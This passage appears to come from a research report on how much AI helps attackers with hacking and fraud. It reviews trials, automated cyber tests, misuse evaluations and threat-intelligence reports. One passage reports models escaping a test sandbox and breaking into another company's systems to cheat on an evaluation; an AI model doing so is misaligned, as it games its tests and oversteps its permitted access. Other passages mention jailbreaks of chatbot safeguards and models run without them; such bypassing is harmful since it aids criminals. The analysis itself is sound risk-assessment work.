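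A trial with experts would also need to measure time or cost, because people who can already do the task would finish it with or without AI. The cheapest existing option for experts would usually be to do the work themselves.

### Keeping up with new models

Trials take so long that their results can be out of date by the time they are published. RAND published its cyber trial in May 2026, after the release of stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to newer AI agents, the agents solved all of them. Participants in Active Site's trial got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks.

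Users can also become more skilled. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of learning to use AI. A company that releases a model needs to know how much the model will help people over the following years, but a trial measures only what a particular group could do with it at the time. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

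Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict uplift from a new model's scores on automated tests. Researchers would then need a new human trial only for spot checks or when the predicted uplift was high enough to cause concern. This would save a lot of time, but it requires a stable relationship between test scores and uplift. There is little data for estimating that relationship, because there have been few trials and each used different tasks and control groups. Active Site's trial also suggests that the relationship may be weak for laboratory work, since the models already had excellent scores on biology tests but made no clear difference in the lab.

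## Automated tests of models and what a high score shows

Most tests of AI models involve no human participants. Researchers give a model a set of tasks, have software or another model grade the results, and publish the share of tasks the model completed. They can do this for every new model, often within days, while a human trial takes months.

In an automated test, nobody attempts the tasks without the model, so the score measures capability, not uplift. High scores have often looked more alarming than they should. But in 2026, automated tests showed that some attacks that used to need an expert had become cheap, and they showed this sooner than a new human trial could have.

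### How the tests work

Many tests of hacking ability are puzzles known as capture the flag. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a security flaw, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. Having a flag makes the puzzles easy to mark, but also easier than real work. The security company Irregular gave ten such puzzles to AI agents, models that can operate a computer and carry out a series of steps by themselves. The agents solved nine. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* points out that a clear definition of success led the agents to keep going after partial progress. In a real break-in, progress is gradual and harder to recognise.

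Irregular also gives the expected cost of each success, which includes the cost of failed attempts. If an attempt costs $2 and works one time in five, a success costs $10 on average. An attacker who can easily try again cares more about that figure than about the success rate.

Longer tests use a simulated network, or cyber range. The UK's AI Security Institute has one called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps across about 20 computers. The institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Testers count how many steps a model completes before it gets stuck. The institute also has shorter tasks at four levels of difficulty. The hardest are for people with more than ten years' experience in security. The easiest are for technical people who know little about security, such as data analysts,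 so even these tasks assume more knowledge than a complete beginner has.

Some harms, such as fraud, can't be tested with capture-the-flag exercises. Researchers instead ask a model questions and score how much its answers would help someone commit the harm. Another model often does the scoring, after the researchers have compared some of its scores with those of human experts.

A model can also get a perfect score because it has already seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model's training data had included material from the test, so it built a new one from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. *path to astra* reports that Astra still did much better than its predecessor on the new test, so memorization probably doesn't explain the improvement.

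Models sometimes cheat as well. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes one case in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking an internal security test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into another AI company's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A score obtained this way would not measure ability at the intended tasks, although the break-in itself was better evidence of hacking ability than solving most test puzzles would be.

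### From capability to risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda object that researchers who study AI and hacking often present a model's completion of a task as direct evidence of risk. A risk assessment normally covers what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. By choosing a task, researchers identify something that could go wrong. The model's score is partial evidence of how often it would happen, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works, but the frequency also depends on the attackers and their victims.

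Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four factors that affect whether attackers adopt a tool and three that affect how much damage follows. They applied all seven to a common kind of misuse, in which an attacker asks a chatbot for technical help:

| Factor | What it covers | Their judgement on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (adoption) | Whether existing attacks become cheaper | No significant saving |
| Scale (adoption) | Whether an attacker can reach many more victims at once | No dramatic change |
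| Ease of use (adoption) | Whether people with little training can use the tool | Somewhat easier, but complete novices still can't carry out a whole attack |
| Evasion (adoption) | Whether attacks get past existing defences more often | No change expected |
| Type of attacker (damage) | How capable the users are and how much harm they intend | Useful to many kinds, including advanced hacking groups |
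| Novelty (damage) | Whether new kinds of attack become possible | Known methods become faster |
| Number of attackers (damage) | Whether less skilled people can join in | No substantial increase |

To measure the models' capability, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions based on a standard catalogue of attackers' methods and put them to three of the leading models of the time. Each model answered at least 90% of the questions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 got slightly more than half right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got a third right. They judged the risk to be moderate, because the help was modest and mainly useful to people who already had technical skills. Someone who saw only the figures might have concluded that chatbots were already dangerous. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also doubted that more refusals would solve the problem, since honest system administrators ask many of the same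 questions.

The judgements in the table seem reasonable, but they are opinions, not measurements. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend comparing a model with the tools attackers already use and with what attackers can do without AI, but they didn't do this for their own 100 questions. If someone using a search engine could also have answered half of them correctly, GPT-4 added little except speed, but if they could have answered only a tenth, it added a great deal. The questions also left out some important parts of an attack, including how to first get into a network.

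Lukošiūtė and Swanda also want testers to report costs. They cite the evaluation group METR, which found that AI could do some tasks for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour. A saving of that size could make an attack worthwhile even if the model did the work no better than a person.

CSIS takes a similar position but puts more weight on who the attacker is. It argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The same model can be nearly useless to a novice who lacks materials and very useful to an organisation that already has them. CSIS therefore recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. A single score can't show these differences, however good the tasks are.

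Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss a good argument for measuring capabilities widely anyway. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threatening, and one that attackers ignore today may suddenly become practical, so broad testing would give early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to decide what to work on, especially if they want to build defences. That is true, but it doesn't show that today's common attacks are the best guide to next year's.

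### A test of help with ordinary fraud

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested models on much more common crimes. The researchers, from the AI Security Institute, consulted police and policy experts and chose three kinds of fraud: romance scams, identity theft, and scams in which a criminal impersonates a company's chief executive. Romance scams alone cost UK victims £106 million a year.

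The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning it to reaching more victims, and wrote two questions for each stage. They prepared versions for three types of offender: an individual without technical skills, an individual with technical skills, and an organised group. In total they ran 1,674 conversations of 12 questions each, or 20,088 evaluations, on 14 models.

Another model, GPT-4.1, scored every response from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured how close the response came to something a criminal could use immediately. "Information access" measured how much the response added to what a criminal could find on the web.

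| Score | Actionability | Share of responses | Information access | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal, or no better than a basic web search | 67.5% |
| 3 | Drafts that need more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4 to 6 | Ready-to-use material or tools | 5.6% | Detailed or hard-to-find guidance | 7.5% |

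Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave little help with these crimes unless someone made a serious effort to get round the safeguards. The actionability scores support this better than the information scores. Almost a third of responses offered something beyond a basic web search, although most of these only organised the information better.

This comparison used experts' judgements of what a person could easily find on the web, not real searches, and the researchers wrote the marking scheme from those judgements. Experts know what to search for, so they may have overestimated what a novice would find. If so, the study understates how much the models help novices. Mai and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest a comparison with real searches. That comparison would still leave out other cheap options, such as buying ready-made material or copying a scam that already works.

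The marking was fairly reliable. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts at 0.72 on actionability, compared with 0.85 among the experts themselves. On information access, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76.

A low score could mean that a model couldn't help or that it wouldn't, because refusals and generic answers both score low. Refusals seem to have affected the scores a lot. Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher, and the highest predicted score for actionability went to a small open model with its safeguards removed. The two models of this kind produced ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their responses, about four times the overall rate.

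The average over all 14 models is therefore misleading when an attacker can choose a model, because a criminal who knows about a more helpful one won't use the other 13. An average over many kinds of fake face is misleading in biometric testing in the same way.

The AI Security Institute's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the study's high scores almost entirely to open models with weakened or removed safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with the paper. The researchers ran most models at several settings, so the two models without safeguards supplied only about 6% of the responses. On that basis, they would account for about a quarter of the high actionability scores, and other models must have produced the rest. Ordinary safeguards therefore did not stop all useful help.

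The type of offender made very little difference to the scores. This doesn't show that models help novices and organised groups equally, because no offender tried to use the answers. The offender's profile changed what the researchers asked, but a novice might not know what to do with a draft that an experienced fraudster could finish in five minutes.

Mai and colleagues tested only text, while much of the fraud that people attribute to AI involves fake images and video. They didn't test document forgery, which is more common than some of the frauds they chose. Their questions were fixed in advance, whereas a real user would adapt to the answers. They also made only simple attempts to get around safeguards, and they expect that more determined attempts would get more help.

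The study also didn't measure how much work a model saves. If Herley is right that answering replies takes the most work in an email scam, a model that could correspond with thousands of people would save a scammer a great deal of effort, even though each message it wrote might score only a 4.

### Novices with AI-written code

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, combined an automated test with a small human study. The researchers designed eight hacking tasks that "script kiddies", opportunistic attackers with little skill, might realistically attempt with few resources. Experts checked that each step was feasible.

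The researchers gave the tasks to ten models from four families. The models rarely refused, and most of them produced functionally complete code. A high score on this test does not show whether a novice could use the code, so the researchers recruited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the tasks. They made some attempts with AI-written code and others with only the internet.

Participants got 0.88 steps further on average with the code (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, they would do better with it on at least seven tasks by chance about one time in 28.

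A separate analysis that compared the eight tasks found no significant effect. It estimated that someone with the code would do better than someone without it 59% of the time (confidence interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few for this analysis to detect the effect, which is plausible since the estimate points in the same direction. Even so, a gain of 0.88 steps is of little use to an attacker who then gets stuck before completing the attack.

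Weaker participants gained most. Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain may be chance, because people who do unusually badly at one task tend to do better at the next, with or without help.

Of the tests that involve ordinary attackers, this one comes closest to measuring uplift, because people attempted the same tasks without AI. But it compared AI with the internet in general, not specifically with the ready-made code that script kiddies mostly run.

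### How RAND's null result went out of date

In RAND's human trial, AI made no significant difference to most completion rates, and almost nobody finished the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, running the company's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck.

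The phishing researchers valued a phisher's time at $5.47 an hour. Even at that rate, the eight hours each participant had in the trial would be worth about $44, more than twice the agent's bill for all the challenges.

The trial's null result was correct for people using chatbots, who had to ask the right questions and carry out the answers themselves. An agent carries out the steps itself, so the user's lack of skill matters much less. The trial ended in January 2026 and Opus 4.6 came out in February, so a policy that relied on the null result would have been out of date after about a month.

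Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote in 2025 that agents often needed custom software and great skill to set up, and that more attackers might adopt them if setup became easier. Sperisen and colleagues now think anyone who can install Claude Code could solve these challenges. If so, at least two of the judgements in the table above need revising for agents, because they are easier to use than chatbots and could bring in less skilled attackers.

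However, the people operating the agent were RAND researchers, not novices, and the study had no control group. RAND's claim about novices is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one given how little the researchers had to do. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes at least one real attacker who seems to fit the claim.

How much an agent adds also depends on what the attacker already has. Sperisen and colleagues note that an agent can now write attack code on demand for known flaws. If ready-made code for a flaw is already in circulation, this mostly saves an unskilled attacker the trouble of finding it, but if none exists, it lets the attacker exploit a flaw they previously could not.

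One model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could similarly exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. Testers also have to reset a system completely between runs, or a later model will look better than it is.

The biggest limitation is that nobody was defending the systems, so the agent's perfect score doesn't measure its ability to avoid detection. Noisy mistakes carry no penalty in a puzzle, but any of them might alert somebody in a real network. If an attack involved 20 risky actions, each with an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm (both numbers are invented), the attacker would go unnoticed only about 36% of the time, even if every action worked.

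Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend testing against active defenders, who could use AI too. Such tests would be much more complex and expensive, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were. Tests on undefended systems still matter, because many real systems have known flaws that nobody has fixed. RAND considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to break into many of these systems very soon, if they can't already.

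### The hardest simulated network

Another weakness of puzzle-like tests is that their designers usually put in a flaw for the attacker to find. In 2026, the AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted flaw. It took five months to design, build and secure. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute worked with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

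The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin gives the details:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
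| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is enough to show that it would succeed in this network most of the time, since a model with a true success rate below 78% would be unlikely to succeed in all 12. The median cost was $168, which would pay for about 42 minutes of a specialist's work at $500,000 a year, the salary Google DeepMind's researchers used in their cost estimates.

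Besides reusing known tools, the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which the institute had not seen in its simulated networks before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

The result has some of the same limits as RAND's. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also tested both models without their usual safeguards against hacking, so a criminal with an ordinary account could not simply pay $168 for the same service.

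That last limit is deliberate, because the institute was doing worst-case testing, which is meant to show what the models could do. The result is therefore not an estimate of how much the public versions help attackers. That would require testing the models with the safeguards on and comparing them with what attackers can already use.

There is also evidence that the ability extends beyond simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

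### How quickly an expert attack becomes cheap

An attack that requires the most advanced model and its developer's cooperation is not a cheap option for ordinary criminals. It could become one when somebody releases an open model of similar ability, because users can remove that model's safeguards.

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open model, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and did about as well on the institute's short tasks as Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's retest. No one has reported testing GLM-5.2 on RAND's challenges. But if it does as well on them as Opus 4.6, challenges that almost nobody could finish with a chatbot in January were within reach of a free, downloadable model by June.

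Open models were further behind on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 had seven months earlier. The institute considers that comparison weaker evidence because it tests models on fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

Open models were also much cheaper. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, cost 28 cents. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker's costs might differ.

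Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that small, cheap open models are already as good as the leading companies' models, and that people will share them without safeguards, as script kiddies do with hacking tools. The institute's measurements suggest that the first claim is exaggerated. The second claim matters more, and it changes little if open models trail the leading ones by a few months.

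If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open model could match it between March and June 2027. This is an extrapolation, and the institute warned that its comparison did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large improvements closed models had made since April 2026.

A tester who decided in late 2025 to study only the cheap attacks that unskilled people were already using might sensibly have chosen scam messages and ready-made attack code, and would probably have found that AI added little. The tester would have left out a complete break-in to a well-secured network, because it needed experts and a lot of money. A year later, a model could do it in a simulation for $168. The tester might still have been right about existing attacks, but would not have foreseen this one from those results.

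A worst-case test would have given some warning, but a pass-or-fail score would not have shown how cheap the attack was. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solve Zero Energy, so they get the same score, even though GPT-6.2 Astra did it for about 40% of the cost. The figures for time and money show that this attack is getting cheaper, and they can be compared with the cost of other routes.

Hacking may be unusual in how quickly this happens. An agent can carry out an entire computer attack by itself, and CSIS notes that developers can easily check whether code works, which makes it easier to train models to write it. Biological work still needs materials, equipment and skilled hands. In August 2026, researchers used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 they made and tested worked. But the project took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive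 laboratory work, and releasing an open model doesn't make any of these cheaper.

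## What attackers have been seen doing

Trials and automated tests show what people could do with AI, but not whether offenders choose to use it or what they would have used instead. The most detailed study of real offenders, from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, found that, up to mid-2026, beginners mostly kept using ready-made scripts, while people who could already program used AI to save time. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

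The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different months and different people. The attackers the NCSC describes use AI mainly to run familiar tools faster and against more targets. The Cambridge researchers had hardly seen anyone do this.

### The Cambridge study

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, going back more than 15 years. Some of the forums cover hacking in general, and others specialise in topics such as romance scams, stolen accounts or cheating at video games. Because anyone can join them, the study describes the everyday cybercrime underground, not organised crime groups or government hackers.

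The researchers searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program to an AI in ordinary language and accepting its code without much scrutiny). They found 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Many probably had little to do with AI, because the search terms also included common words such as "model" and "prompt".

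That was too many to read, so the researchers used software to sort the threads by topic and then analysed 3,203 of them closely. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics. For the other 2,603, they used an AI model to pick out threads that seemed to be about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

About 80% of the threads the AI model picked were relevant, but its more detailed labels were almost always wrong. For example, it labelled 106 threads as accounts of someone overcoming a barrier with AI, and the researchers had to disregard that figure. The threads it picked would also have been misleading by themselves, because nearly all were about coding, and the random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

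### Beginners and skilled offenders

Beginners got little benefit from AI coding tools. They still relied mostly on other people's scripts and methods, which are sold or shared for free on the forums. More experienced members warned them that AI-written code is hard to fix if you can't tell which part is broken. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners successfully using crime-oriented chatbots to learn or to build working tools.

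This is direct evidence about the cheapest existing route, which the human trials mostly left out. If a beginner can download a working script for free, AI can't save them money, so it can help only by being better or easier to use. But sellers often give scripts away only after the scripts have become less effective. A beginner might therefore gain more from an AI model that could write a new script than the old one's price suggests.

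People who could already program found AI more useful, but mostly for routine work. They used it instead of search engines and reference sheets to look up error messages and write standard code. Many of their success stories came from legitimate jobs or hobbies. Checking the results took up some of the time they saved. In the data up to the end of 2025, the researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw.

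Forum members were more excited about chatbots that sellers advertised as built for crime. They often asked for free access but rarely described doing anything useful with these chatbots. The apparent developers of one such product withdrew it and admitted that anyone could get similar results by bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards. Hughes and colleagues cite a smaller study, by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, that also found very little successful use of these products in 160 forum threads.

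Getting around the safeguards was becoming harder. From late 2024, forum members complained that working methods were difficult to find and usually lasted a week or less. They could use open models instead, but found these slower and less capable. The researchers conclude that safeguards add cost and delay, so they can prevent crime on a large scale even if a determined person can defeat them. This conclusion carries some weight because, as they remark, it is surprising in a paper so critical of the AI industry.

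### Where AI caught on

Offenders adopted AI most readily for schemes that earn very little per attempt and so need many attempts. They used it to fill websites with text to attract advertising money, write e-books, run fake social media accounts and write to romance scam victims. People had already automated much of this work. AI helped offenders vary what they produced to make the automation harder for platforms to recognise.

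These schemes still needed a lot of human effort, and most people running them didn't get rich. As more people used AI to produce the same kind of website, each site earned less. Some romance scammers thought they were losing potential victims to chatbots that kept lonely people company. Others responded by focusing on fewer victims and giving each one more personal attention.

Faked sexual images are a more serious case. One advertisement from 2023 offered to make them for $1 each. People could charge for this service, which suggests that many buyers couldn't easily make the images themselves. In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, could produce sexualised images of real people without any special skill. Hughes and colleagues consider AI-assisted harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. Their evidence supports Kapoor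 and colleagues' earlier judgement that AI can add a great deal of risk even when the harm is crude and the offender has no skill.

### Two scenarios for cybercrime

The researchers compared what they saw with two imagined futures. They call the more disruptive one the "Stand-Alone Complex", after the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this scenario, a criminal can buy a "crime gang in a box", a set of AI agents that does most of a gang's work. The number of attacks grows, and offenders compete fiercely for victims and infected computers. People still have to maintain the system, but their work takes less skill.

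In the milder scenario, "vibercrime", offenders use AI for coding and simple administration, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. Skilled programmers get somewhat more done. More beginners join in because less skill is needed, and they flood the market with unreliable products they don't understand.

By mid-2026, Hughes and colleagues had seen elements of both, though in much less dramatic forms than the names suggest. AI had become an ordinary programming aid, as in vibercrime, but it had not made beginners competent. The closest thing to the Stand-Alone Complex was the large-scale automation of fake accounts and websites. They found almost no discussion of using AI agents to run the infrastructure behind attacks, such as networks of infected computers.

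### What changed in 2026

The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026. From January, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, about when legitimate programmers did. They still used it mostly for general software that an illegal business happens to need. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and more people complained that their AI-written programs had become hard to maintain.

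Offenders also began to use agents for dull administrative tasks and for running fake accounts. But AI coding seems to have become something everyone had rather than a source of extra profit. People announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Many reported falling prices for software work.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for earlier years. The AI model selected 548 of the 575 threads the researchers analysed in the update, and they had already found that this method favours long discussions of coding. Random sampling would probably have shown more of the other uses. Still, mentions of Claude across the forums also rose rapidly in early 2026, so the move towards AI coding is probably real.

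### The rise since September 2026

The NCSC published its account of more recent attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on 24 November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", which direct AI agents to look for and exploit weaknesses. Their developers intended them for testing an organisation's defences with permission.

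The NCSC stressed that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses and that the tools the agents operate give a typical attacker no new capability. But agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, and adapt immediately when something fails. They are also cheap to run against many targets, which the agency attributes largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

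*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network. The agents are noisy and easy to detect for now, but the NCSC warns that this could change if developers make future frameworks stealthier. It thinks ordinary good security could have prevented nearly everything it saw.

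In an earlier forecast, the NCSC considered it almost certain that by 2027 AI would help attackers exploit known flaws, increasing the number of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

The NCSC's 2026 annual review gives a better idea of what attacks normally look like. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, had to help with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords or deceiving people. The period covered ends just as the reported rise begins, so the figures can't show whether that rise happened.

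Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. When the NCSC's annual review came out on 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws companies were finding, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise since September.

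The NCSC may simply have needed time to recognise the pattern. AI-assisted attacks can also increase without any increase in total attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a month, and the number involving AI goes from 50 to 300 while the total stays the same (invented figures). AI-assisted attacks have then increased sixfold, but only because existing attackers have changed their methods. They might do more damage by working faster, but the sixfold rise would greatly exaggerate the added harm. Without figures for all attacks, it is hard to tell how much of the rise is new activity.

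### What Google and Anthropic report

Google's threat intelligence group regularly reports on how attackers use AI, drawing on incidents Google's security staff investigate, misuse of Google's Gemini models, and the group's own research. According to Google's *AI risk and resilience*, state-backed groups used AI mainly to save time in early 2025 and largely failed to gain new offensive capabilities.

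In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity and were also deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malicious software. A May 2026 Google report described attackers' "industrial-scale application" of AI. In *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, the Google analyst Larsen (2026) explains that the report also included the first criminal Google had identified targeting a previously unknown flaw with an exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop.

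The September 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) takes its title from Google's researchers, who added "in some capacity". The researchers assumed this rather than counting users, and it would be true of an attacker who used a chatbot only to translate an email. By November, Google was describing attackers who had moved on to frameworks in which several agents work together.

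The size of the change is hard to judge from these announcements. The last quarter of 2025 was announced as the start of a "new operational phase", but Google later reported "productivity gains" for that quarter in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. The two descriptions could both be accurate if a few attackers were doing something new and most were just saving time.

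Anthropic has published more about individual offenders. Its September 2026 threat report covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, describes four hacking cases:

- a spying campaign in line with Russian interests, which hit more than 20 government and defence organisations;
- two undergraduates in China whose automated search produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month;
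- criminals linked to a well-known group, who obtained access to more than 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours;
- a lone activist who targeted European political parties.

Anthropic (2026) concludes that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." It judges that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people. If that is right, AI has replaced a lot of labour. But none of the four cases clearly involves a novice. An undergraduate who can organise a search for unknown flaws may know far more about computers than the beginners on the Cambridge forums. The low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies is a better example of someone doing something they couldn't do before, though one case doesn't show how common this is.

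Anthropic also warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. A broader Anthropic dataset covers 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts took 13,873 recorded actions, or about 17 each on average, covering every stage of an attack. That average suggests that many users did more than ask a single question, although a few very active users could account for most of the total.

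### How the accounts fit together

The sources differ in whom they observe, when, and what they count as help:

| Source | Period or date | Offenders covered | New abilities | More or faster activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to July 2026 | Members of open cybercrime forums | No sign of widespread change | Mainly spam, fake accounts and romance scams |
| Anthropic's threat report | December 2025 to August 2026 | Selected users of Claude | Small groups doing work that used to need many experts | Yes |
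| Google | Reports from November 2025 to November 2026 | Criminals and state-backed groups | Some, including an exploit for an unknown flaw | Yes |
| NCSC | September to November 2026 | Attackers of organisations that reported incidents | None for a typical attacker | Yes |

All of them describe attackers using AI to do familiar work with less labour. The Cambridge researchers also point out that the attackers in a spying campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025 used AI to coordinate openly available tools. Even advanced models often succeed with simple methods. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that most of them used basic methods to get in.

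The accounts also broadly agree that skill still helps. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, linked the growing risk to the use of AI "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", which matches what forum members said about coding. But the agents that attackers have used since September may need less skill, since RAND's researchers gave their agent no meaningful hacking knowledge and it still solved every challenge.

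Timing explains much of the apparent conflict between the Cambridge study and the NCSC. The Cambridge data stop in July, about two months before the NCSC noticed the rise. The forum members who preferred ready-made scripts were also mostly comparing them with chatbot code that they had to run and fix themselves. An agent can run the ready-made tools for them. These attackers no longer have to choose between AI and ready-made tools, so a fair test would compare the tools alone with the same tools run by an agent.

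The NCSC said that the tools provided no new capability, but in the same post it described the frameworks as contributing to "an uplift in capability". Both statements make sense if the first is about what the tools can do and the second is about what an attacker can get done with an agent running them. As with scams, a test that measured only success rates would miss the harm from a larger number of attempts.

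The NCSC also makes its comparison with a "typical" attacker, who already has these tools and presumably knows how to use them. A beginner who could download the same tools but not operate them might gain a great deal from an agent. The NCSC's statement therefore doesn't rule out that agents give novices a new ability, and the Cambridge data are too old to show whether many novices have gained one.

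Sources disagree about whether attackers are using AI to find or exploit unknown flaws. Google believes AI helped a criminal exploit one, and Anthropic reports possible discoveries by the two students. The Cambridge researchers saw no credible example on the forums up to the end of 2025, and the NCSC saw only old weaknesses in the attacks it described. Most likely, a few capable people have started using AI this way, while most attackers don't need to. The theory of attack cost predicts this pattern as long as old flaws remain common. The exceptions still matter, because one exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used software could do more damage than a great many ordinary attacks.

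### Who is missing

Offenders who succeed with AI have good reasons not to post about it, because posting would attract competitors and perhaps the police. The Cambridge researchers reply that successful methods normally spread anyway, because someone starts selling a tool or a guide, and that anyone who demonstrated that AI worked would earn money and admiration. They saw plenty of sharing for spam, where AI was useful, but very little for hacking.

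This argument is reasonable, but a lack of discussion on a forum is hard to interpret. The number of threads about writing articles with AI also fell over time, and the researchers think this may be because the methods had started to work and people no longer needed to discuss them. Unlike the hackers, the spammers shared a burst of successes early on. But hackers could have shared theirs in private groups or on other chat services, and the researchers acknowledge that the forums may be losing importance.

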